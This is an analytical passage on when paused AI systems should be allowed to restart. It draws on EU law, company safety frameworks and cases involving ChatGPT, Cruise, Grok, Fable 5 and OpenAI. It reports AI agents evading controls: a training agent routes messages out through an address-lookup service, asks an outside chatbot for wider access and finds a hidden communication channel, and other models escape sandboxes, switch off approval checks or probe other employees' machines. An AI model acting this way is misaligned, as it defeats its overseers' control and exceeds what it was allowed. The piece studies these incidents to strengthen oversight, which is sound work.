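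Article 79 of the EU AI Act lets a national authority intervene when an AI system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its national market. The order must state its exact grounds, so the company knows which faults to address. Another member state or the European Commission can object to a ban, and if the Commission finds it unjustified, the country must withdraw it. The Act has no matching procedure for a system that its maker has repaired since the ban.

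The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the most capable models offers to take measures to reduce the risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Article 93 does not require the provider to show that the measures work before the case closes.

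The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. Article 20 does not yet apply, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published by the EU in July 2025, comes closest to a restart rule. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. If a signatory judges a model's large-scale risks unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, and add safeguards. It must then repeat the full process of identifying and analysing the risks, and may proceed only if it finds them acceptable.

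Repeating the whole assessment can expose faults that a test of the original failure would miss, as the wider reviews of the 737 MAX and Davis-Besse did. But the developer both writes and applies the criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code does not specifically require it to replay the original failure.

### Company policies

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company applies the Code. If the remaining risk is too high before release, the model "is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented that sufficiently minimize risk". After an incident, OpenAI's response teams investigate "the root cause, scope, and impact", then the company works on longer-term solutions. The framework has no rule on when a paused model may run again, and it doesn't require OpenAI to finish those solutions first. A serious incident can require OpenAI to reassess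 a model covered by the AI Act and update its safety report, but the framework doesn't require the update before a restart.

Two of OpenAI's practices would be useful in a restart rule. When OpenAI approves a model, it records why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might stop holding. If a failure meets one of those conditions, the record shows which part of the argument OpenAI has to rebuild. OpenAI has also treated models as having reached a dangerous level of capability when it could not rule this out. A restart rule could likewise count doubt about a remedy against restarting, and state how much doubt is acceptable rather than require certainty.

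OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a model at the High level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and that a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is a condition for restarting, but specifying safeguards does not show that they work. It also applies only to models with Critical capabilities, so it does not cover a less capable model that misbehaves.

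In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting that framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. A significant number of research jobs involving its new Astra model and cybersecurity remained on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI was tightening its requirements, but a developer could also loosen its rules during a pause. Whoever sets a restart condition should fix the version of the rules that applies, or require the developer to publish and justify any change.

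The 2025 rules already allow one such change. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The longer a pause lasts, the more likely such a release becomes, so OpenAI could be deciding whether to restart and whether to lower its standard at the same time.

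The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a more explicit rule. If Anthropic could not give a model the required safeguards, even as a stopgap, it would replace the model with a less capable one. Once Anthropic could meet the required standard, "the model may be re-deployed". Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause when safeguards are inadequate. Any delay now depends partly on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors.

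Without a duty to pause, the policy needs no condition for ending a pause. The argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may leave less careful developers in the lead, but a rival's progress is not evidence that a model's fault has been fixed. Anthropic still halted several kinds of work in 2026 and chose its own terms for resuming them.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework applies when a model reaches a critical capability level, at which it could cause severe harm without extra protection. Before releasing the model, Google must prepare a safety case, and an internal governance body must find it adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The framework has no separate approval for restarting a paused model.

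A developer could simply repeat its first-release process, but that process may have missed the fault the first time. Suppose that the company with the invented software agent had tested it in 500 ordinary sessions before release. With refusals in 0.4% of sessions, about two of the 500 would have included one, and the agent misbehaves after only 5% of refusals. The chance of seeing no failure would be:

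0.95 × 0.95 = about 90%

If the company reran the same test after the pause, an unrepaired agent would again pass about nine times in ten. A first-release rule is therefore too weak for a restart unless the developer also adds the trigger situation to the tests.

### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT there. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. It also noted that ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about people.

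On 11 April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do, with a deadline of 30 April for most of it:

- publish a notice explaining how ChatGPT uses personal data, and show it to people before they sign up;
- change the legal basis it claimed for training on personal data to consent or legitimate interest;
- give people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a way to object to the use of their data and to have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted;
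- ask users' ages as soon as the service returned, submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May and put it into effect by 30 September;
- run a public information campaign by 15 May.

Service returned on 28 April. By then the Garante could see the new notices, the objection form and the age questions. OpenAI said that it could not yet correct false statements, so it offered deletion instead. It had promised age verification and an information campaign by set dates but had not yet delivered either.

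The evidence therefore showed that OpenAI had made several changes. The list did not require tests of whether ChatGPT now made fewer false statements about people or how easily a child could get access by entering a false date of birth.

The Garante let ChatGPT restart before deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law, and its investigation continued. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for not reporting a March 2023 data breach. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

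### Cruise's driverless permits, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to test cars without a driver and to offer them to the public. Cruise could still test with a safety driver on board.

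The department's announcement said, "There is no set time for a suspension." The department gave Cruise the steps for applying to have its permits restored, and said it would not approve the application until Cruise had met the requirements "to the department's satisfaction". The announcement did not list the steps, so the public could not follow Cruise's progress. It also set no deadline for the department to answer an application. The FDA does have a deadline for answering a drug company's response to a clinical hold.

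In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision. The department had also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise disputed the accusation, which concerned whether it had shown officials the video of the car dragging the pedestrian. A year later, in a federal criminal case over the same crash, the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The recall addressed the driving fault, but as at Davis-Besse, the regulator still had reason to doubt the organisation that would supply the evidence for a restart.

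General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. California had not restored the driverless permits, so the pause became a permanent withdrawal.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026

In January 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. A few days later X, the social network where many of the images appeared, announced limits on editing pictures of real people.

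Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January. Its communications regulator said it had confirmed that X had put the required safety measures in place. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X sent a letter describing the steps it was taking. The Indonesian ministry called the restoration conditional and said it could block Grok again if it found further violations.

Malaysia therefore relied on confirmation that X had made changes, and Indonesia relied on a written account from the company and a plan to check later. Neither government's announcement included test results. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in late January, after X had announced its limits, still obtained sexualised images in more than half of their attempts, even when they told it that the people shown had not consented. The reporters worked outside both countries, so their results do not show exactly what users there could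 have produced. But the tests were simple enough that either regulator could have run its own before restoring access.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

The US Department of Commerce's directive of 12 June 2026 covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) counts 19 days because users regained access on 1 July. Some US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June.

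The jailbreak Amazon researchers had reported was a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic responded with two kinds of evidence. It first tested whether the bypass mattered, and found that several less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. If those results hold, the technique gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. A drug company makes a similar argument when it persuades the FDA that the suspicion behind a clinical hold was mistaken.

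Anthropic also trained a new classifier to counter the technique. The classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

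This evidence was stronger than any on the public record for ChatGPT's return in Italy or Grok's in Asia, because it concerned the original failure and a government body had run its own tests. Its main weakness is that it reached the public through Anthropic, which did not say how many attempts the 99% figure was based on.

TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* reports that the government lifted the ban after Anthropic also agreed to closer oversight. Anthropic promised to give government evaluators early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments may make later failures easier to catch, but they are not evidence that Anthropic had fixed this one. The government published no restart condition, so outsiders cannot tell how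 much weight it gave to the classifier, the comparison with weaker models or the commitments.

The case also showed that there is no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four criteria: how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. A regulator could use such a scale to require that no known jailbreak exceeds a stated severity. Developers could meet that condition, unlike a demand for no jailbreaks at all. But the scale would bind the companies writing it, so a regulator should set the acceptable level itself.

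### Bills and lawsuits in the United States

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident, such as when the system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction or its unintended conduct kills at least ten people. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if their operators offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

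The bill has no clause on what evidence would lift an order. The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile, and the petition fails if the Secretary does not decide within five days. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

These are ways to contest an order, and would be little help to a company that accepts the order and repairs its system. Few developers could find a fault, build a remedy and test it in 48 hours. A company that had good evidence after three months would have no set procedure for presenting it. The bill would be much better with a clause like the one for clinical holds, which lets the sponsor send its evidence whenever it is ready and requires the FDA to answer.

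One provision of the bill would help with a later restart by requiring the company to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and records of its operation. Investigators would need both to replay the failure. However, the government audit that the bill requires only checks that the company has carried out the order.

The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began in such a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

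Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* describes companion bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both also in committee. The bills would pause systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations until a federal safety and review process is running. That condition depends on the government's readiness to review systems rather than on a fault in any particular system, so a developer could not end the pause sooner by changing its system.

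Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 28 September he requested a temporary injunction that would stop the company from developing AI models "without independent third-party guardrails and approval", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Press summaries of the request name neither an approving body nor a standard for approval. An order in those words would require outside approval without specifying what evidence it should be based on.

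The hearing may not settle what would make a new model safe enough to develop either, because the judge could rule on the motion under a law against deceptive and unfair trade practices without deciding that question. Uthmeier argues that the state need only show a substantial likelihood of winning its case, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026) reports that a federal judge had returned the suit to state court earlier in September. The motion was still pending in November, according to Excélsior's *Organizaciones demandan a OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta y Google para frenar la IA*.

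That month, a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court to use California's law on unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models.

Eight more states each sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). Excélsior reports that the states want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI models unless it can guarantee that they conform to human values. Developers cannot yet reliably detect misalignment, let alone guarantee its absence. Unless the states accept something short of a guarantee, there would be no practical way to end the ban.

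## Describing the failure and writing the restart conditions

A demand that a model be guaranteed to share human values gives its developer nothing to test. Conditions that a developer can meet come from studying the failure itself, and the work goes best in this order:

1. Describe the failure as an observable event, with its trigger situation, frequency and harm.
2. Preserve the records.
3. Search for the same failure elsewhere.
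4. Identify causes in the model, its safeguards, its environment and the organisation.
5. Choose a remedy for each cause.
6. Write conditions that name the claim, the test, the passing result, the judge and the scope of the restart.

OpenAI's pause of September 2026 is a good test case for this procedure. The company described the failure in detail, stated a condition for restarting, and later explained what it had done to meet that condition.

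### OpenAI's September incident

OpenAI was training an agent to find obscure information in a stored copy of the web. The agent was not supposed to have access to the live internet. On 20 September it received a question about the author of a blog post, and its search tool returned unrelated results.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's report on what happened next. The agent tried other search engines, without success. It guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a benchmark for finding hard-to-locate information, so it downloaded the benchmark's questions from the stored web and searched them for the answer. Then it tried to contact a public chatbot, but the network blocked the request. Finally, it discovered that the training environment's service for looking up internet addresses could still reach the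 outside, and used that service to pass messages to another company's chatbot. After the chatbot correctly answered a test question about the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked for ways to get wider access to the web.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had set a 30-minute limit. Its teams were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within that time that a serious security alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

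OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had "validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming of the system". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

The press was also told of a looser condition, that OpenAI should be confident it had additional safeguards. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, connects the pause with other incidents, in which OpenAI agents searching federal websites went beyond their instructions. Some found developer keys for government data, and others reposted public information elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI disclosed its review of these incidents hours before announcing the pause. Anyone judging the restart needs to know which failure the pause was meant to address, because closing a gap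 in a training network does not stop agents from misusing websites they are allowed to visit.

Reports also give different dates for the incident. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates it to 2 September. OpenAI's post of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September, as does the incident report. The earlier date is probably a typo that dropped the zero.

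### Describe the failure and keep the records

A description of the failure should record what an observer could have seen. For the September failure, it might read: "After its permitted searches failed, an agent in an offline training task sent questions to an outside chatbot through the environment's address-lookup service." A tester can recreate that situation and see whether the same thing happens. "The model went rogue" is an interpretation, and two people could disagree about whether it was still true after a repair.

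Writing it this way also shows that the trigger situation had two parts: a task that the agent could not finish with its permitted tools, and an open route to the internet. Closing the route removes only the second part, so an agent given an impossible task in another environment may still look for a way out of that environment.

To state a frequency, the operator has to count opportunities as well as failures. For the invented agent, the opportunities are the 240 sessions with a refusal, not all 60,000. If nobody can count the opportunities, the operator should say so in the description. The description should also separate the harm that occurred from the harm that could plausibly have occurred. The September agent gained little from the chatbot, but a channel that carries questions out of a closed environment could also carry confidential data.

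Someone must also decide whether a failed attempt counts as an incident. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi argues that it should, even if a safeguard prevents it or the model gives up. That is the right rule for a restart decision because attempts show how the model behaves. An operator that counted only successes would be measuring how well the barriers work, and could declare the model repaired while it was still trying to get past them every day.

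The records need protection before anyone repairs anything, because a repair can destroy the only means of repeating the failure. The operator should save:

- the exact model version, its instructions and its settings;
- the permissions it held and a copy of the environment;
- the full record of each session;
- every alert, with the time and the response.

OpenAI published guidelines on safety documentation on 28 September, during its pause. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend keeping agents' session records in a form that nobody can alter, such as write-once storage. This guards against accidental edits and against an agent that tries to hide what it did.

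Records of good behaviour are also useful. In the invented example, the company should keep records of the 228 sessions in which the agent accepted a refusal, so that investigators can work out what was different about the other 12.

### Search for the same failure elsewhere

The failure people notice may be one of many. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI broadly reviewed its models' activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

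Investigators should also look for the same weakness in the environment. After July, OpenAI had cut many of the connections between its training systems and the internet, but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard reports that when OpenAI set AI agents to attack these services, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one that gave them limited internet access. Repairing only the address-lookup service would have left those other routes open.

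Other models may also have inherited the fault, because developers often use one model to write another's training data or grade its answers. Under OpenAI's guidelines, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers should be able to identify every such use of a misaligned model so that they can undo the effects if necessary.

A search that finds nothing can still help. Suppose the company with the invented agent also uses the same model as a purchasing agent, which has met 90 refusals without a failure. If it shared the 5% failure rate, the chance of that would be:

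0.95^90 = about 1%

Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, and investigators should ask how the two agents differ. Perhaps the agent that failed can open a shared folder where staff have left passwords, and the purchasing agent cannot.

### Find the causes and choose remedies

The passwords in the folder only gave the agent the means to act, so clearing them out would not be enough to justify a restart. If the company removed them and replayed the refused sessions, the agent might still try to do the same things and fail. Investigators should look for a cause at all four levels, even after they have found a convincing one.

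The September incident had causes at every level. The table sets them against the measures in OpenAI's incident report and its guidelines.

| Level | What went wrong | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent kept looking for ways round its restrictions | OpenAI will not resume training that model |
| Safeguards | The run did not stop automatically after the alert | The guidelines call for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time |
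| Environment | The address-lookup service could reach the internet | Two independent layers of blocking, and a list of permitted lookups |
| Organisation | Staff were unsure whether to stop the run | The guidelines make senior leaders accountable for incident response |

The fix to the environment addresses the cause well. OpenAI says that either layer of blocking alone would have prevented the access, so one layer can fail without allowing the access again.

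The automatic pause fits the failure less well. In September a reviewer acknowledged the alert, and the run continued. If the acknowledgement came within the time limit, a rule that acts only on ignored alerts would not have stopped the run. The August rule fits better because it requires a pause unless someone shows that the alert is false.

The model is the hardest level to repair. OpenAI said its training reward had already correctly penalised the behaviour, so adding a penalty was not an obvious remedy. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, for serious cases, the guidelines ask researchers to experiment on the training itself. They might remove one part of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears, or run the model repeatedly from the same point to see how often it makes the same choice.

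A failure may also result from incomplete instructions. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions outside the simulated network. According to OpenAI, the institute identified the instructions as a potential contributing cause, since they did not explicitly say how the agents could and could not use the internet. Clearer instructions are easy to add and worth adding, but they are not enough for a model that sometimes ignores them.

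If the operator decides not to remedy a cause, it should write down why. It should also avoid remedies that would make later evidence unreliable. In hypothetical safety cases that Anthropic sketched in 2024, the developer generally does not train a model against any measurement the case will rely on, because the model might learn to stop setting off the warning while keeping the fault.

### Write the conditions before testing

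Each restart condition should answer five questions:

- Claim: what must now be true, in terms that match the description of the failure?
- Test: how will someone find out?
- Passing result: what number or observation is good enough?
- Judge: who decides whether the system has passed?
- Scope: which model version, with which safeguards, may resume which activities?

A judge should be able to repeat the test, or at least inspect it closely. Even a measure that looks objective can fail this requirement. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders that developers prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to exceed a set level of capability. The leaders want to base these levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from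 its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

Scope is easy to forget because people tend to talk about a pause as if everything stops and restarts together. OpenAI handled this well in August. Help Net Security reports that it assessed individual workloads before letting them resume and gathered evidence from smaller training runs before going ahead with its largest.

The passing result should be in writing before testing begins, together with the number of tests and the rules for leaving any out. Otherwise the people running the tests can, even with good intentions, keep going until they get a result they like. Suppose the invented agent's developers test it in batches of 20 refusals and treat one clean batch as success. An unrepaired agent would get through a single batch cleanly about 36% of the time (0.95^20). If the developers may try five batches, the chance that at least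 one is clean is:

1 − (1 − 0.36)^5 = about 89%

The same five batches contain 100 refusals in total. If the developers had agreed beforehand that all 100 must be clean, the unrepaired agent would pass less than 1% of the time.

An investigation can still change what the conditions should cover. For example, the company might learn that its agent also breaks the rules when a permission request times out. The original wording, which mentions only refusals, would be too narrow. The company should add timeouts to the conditions, repeat any tests that the change affects, and keep the old wording beside the new. It should also record the amendment's date, the reason for it, who approved it, and whether that person had already seen test results.

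An amendment that makes a condition easier to meet needs more justification. It may be reasonable if the original test measured the wrong thing. A failed test or an approaching product launch does not justify it, since neither adds to what is known about the fault.

### Use a safety case to find the false assumption

A set of restart conditions can have gaps. Writing a safety case helps expose them because the developer has to connect the evidence to an overall claim, such as "training this model will not harm anyone outside the company", and state the assumptions the argument depends on. An incident shows that at least one assumption was false or missing. To restart, the developer must either make that assumption true and show that it now holds, or rebuild the argument without it.

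OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect attempts that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption. Monitoring did produce an alert, but an alert was only useful if someone or something then stopped the run. The assumption that this would happen also proved false, and OpenAI's statement did not mention it.

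The company added barriers to make its assumption about access hold. It could instead have tried to argue that the model would do no harm even with internet access, but that would have required dependable evidence about the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on security and sandboxes.

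OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, say that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). The guidelines describe full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and say that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

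Several of the guidelines would be valuable in any restart. A person from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The developer must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. The dissent report is especially useful after a failure because the people who wrote the original case have already missed one false assumption.

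Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, are sceptical of how AI developers and researchers have used safety cases. Their main complaint is that the argument often starts too late, when developers call a finished model safe because they could not find a problem with it. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and testing is only one part of their argument. By that standard, a developer cannot justify a restart merely by repeating the failed test and seeing nothing wrong. It should also explain which decisions about training, network design or staffing let the failure happen, and what it has changed.

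They also warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that approves a decision already made. A developer with an expensive system standing idle has a strong incentive to write such a document. They discuss a related objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases can distort people's thinking and that developers would do better to focus on collecting evidence. But someone still has to say what the evidence for a restart should show, and a written argument makes that easier to challenge.

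In guidelines published six months after the critique, OpenAI addressed part of it by asking for a safety case during training. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a safety case by stage because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

They oppose turning safety arguments into hard standards because a safety case should change along with the system. This seems to count against fixed passing results. But a passing result that can change during the test offers no protection. A developer can respect both principles by fixing the result for one restart decision and reviewing the whole argument before the next.

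### How OpenAI ended the pause

OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, and published its account on 23 October. Teams of its own AI agents had attacked the research systems and found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of the virtual machines that isolate agents from the underlying computers, and a hidden channel through which agents could communicate. OpenAI said it had used these discoveries to strengthen its defences and had made large-scale red-teaming part of the safety cases used to decide whether training can proceed.

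The company also reported that the attacking agents had found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or routes that the monitors would detect. A route that the monitors would detect was not necessarily safe, because in September the run had continued for hours after the monitoring raised an alert.

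Outsiders could check very little of the original condition. The only public evidence that the gap was closed was OpenAI's description of its new controls, which had not been independently tested. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and said they had not verified the fixes.

There was better evidence that the red-teaming had taken place. It found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and Brotli's maintainers published a record of the flaw and released updated versions. Outsiders could confirm that the exercise had found something real, but not how thorough it had been. The condition did not specify how much red-teaming was required or what result would pass, so almost any further attack on the system would have satisfied it. Nor did the condition require a working automatic stop,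 although the same report had described how the stop failed.

There are good reasons to withhold technical details. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in remarks quoted by NDTV Profit that when its agents find vulnerabilities in other companies, those companies will decide whether to disclose them. But OpenAI could have said in September, without helping an attacker, how long the red-teaming would last, what would count as a route to the internet, and how quickly a run had to stop after an alert.

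The October account also confirmed that OpenAI had removed live internet access from frontier training in the preceding months and will keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not say what those improvements would look like, so there is no public test for restoring access.

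According to InfoCom, OpenAI later said that the September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Publishing exact restart conditions would not remove that disadvantage, but it would give other developers a definite standard to match and let governments ask whether they meet it.

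### When nobody can find the cause

An operator that cannot find the cause has three reasonable choices: narrow the permitted use, contain the harm, or stay paused.

Narrowing the use works when the operator knows the trigger situation and can keep the system away from it. The company in the invented example could limit its agent to tasks for which it already has every permission it needs. If this cut refusals from 240 to 24 in 60,000 sessions, the expected number of failures would fall from 12 to about one. The agent would be unchanged, so the company would have to decide in advance whether one failure was tolerable and keep checking that refusals stayed rare.

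Containment is the better choice when the operator doesn't know what triggers the failure but can limit the damage regardless, as Boeing did with the 787's battery. A capable model needs more than one barrier. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face breach that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and its offline training now combines several barriers with monitoring. A restart based on containment should require testing each barrier with the others switched off, because one strong barrier can hide the failure of the rest.

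The system should stay paused if the operator can neither avoid the trigger nor limit the harm to a level it has agreed to accept. The operator can set a date for reviewing new evidence, as long as nobody treats that date as permission to restart. Investigators can usually keep studying the model in a sealed environment during the pause.

### Two sets of conditions for the invented agent

Suppose the company has finished its investigation. The agent treats a refusal as an obstacle, no filter checks its actions, it can read passwords in a shared folder, and nobody has practised shutting it down. A poor set of restart conditions might read:

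- The developer has improved the agent's safety training.
- The agent scores at least 90% on a general safety benchmark.
- At least 30 days have passed since the last failure.
- The agent completes 2,500 ordinary sessions without acting outside its permissions.
- Management is confident that the agent is safe.

The company could meet all of these conditions without fixing anything that caused the failure. Even the 2,500-session trial, which looks like the most serious requirement, would include only about ten refusals, so an unrepaired agent would pass about 60% of the time. The last condition leaves out what management should base its confidence on.

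A better set addresses each cause:

| Claim | Test | Passing result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a refusal, the agent stops or asks a person | 600 refusals in a sealed copy of the company's systems, using situations that the remedy's developers have not seen | At most three attempts to get round a refusal | Internal audit team |
| A new filter blocks forbidden actions | Testers make 600 forbidden attempts, including by routes the agent has not used before | No forbidden action takes effect | Outside security firm |
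| The agent cannot read any working passwords | A search of everything the agent can open, before restart and every week afterwards | None found before restart; the agent stops if a later search finds one | Internal audit team |
| Staff can stop the agent promptly | Three unannounced drills, including one at night | The agent stops within five minutes every time | Internal audit team |

The named version of the agent may return to sorting mail with the filter switched on, but it may not open payroll or customer records. If the company changes the model or the filter, it must repeat the tests of both before using the new combination.

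The conditions allow the agent to break the rules up to three times in 600 refusals. An unrepaired agent would be expected to do so about 30 times, so meeting the limit would mean roughly a tenfold reduction. An agent at the limit would still make about one attempt in every 200 refusals, which is why the filter has its own test. If the agent made 20 attempts and the filter blocked them all, the company would still fail its first condition. It could propose an open amendment to rely on the filter alone, but it would have to explain why it now trusted one barrier against an agent that kept trying to get past it.

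## Testing whether the remedy works

The conditions for the invented agent require 600 refused permissions and 600 forbidden attempts, but the value of those trials depends on which situations they test. A developer can replay the original failure, try new versions of the situation that caused it, have people or models attack the repaired system, and check whether the repair has broken something else. A remedy can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a restart normally needs all four.

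### Replaying the original failure

A replay test reruns the recorded circumstances of the original failure with the remedy in place. In a live replay, the developer rebuilds the environment and lets the model act again. In a recorded replay, the developer feeds the log of the model's past actions to a new safeguard, such as a monitor, and checks whether the safeguard reacts. A recorded replay cannot show that the model behaves better, because the model takes no new actions.

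In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had redeployed its long-running model after evaluating the new monitor with a live replay. It described the sample only as "a small set" of environments and gave no detection rate for either the new monitor or the older safeguards.

In the misses that OpenAI judged to be of low severity, the harm was small, but the model was still going beyond its task. Besides the command to kill every process, it started a second coding agent with its approval checks switched off, although it didn't need to. In another session it logged in to other machines assigned to its user and tried, without success, to enter machines belonging to other employees. OpenAI did not report whether the model went beyond its task less often than before, so the replay is evidence of better detection but provides little evidence about the model's behaviour.

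A live replay also has to run long enough. In one evaluation, the same model was instructed to post its results only on Slack, a messaging service. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. A replay that stopped after 30 minutes would have recorded no violation.

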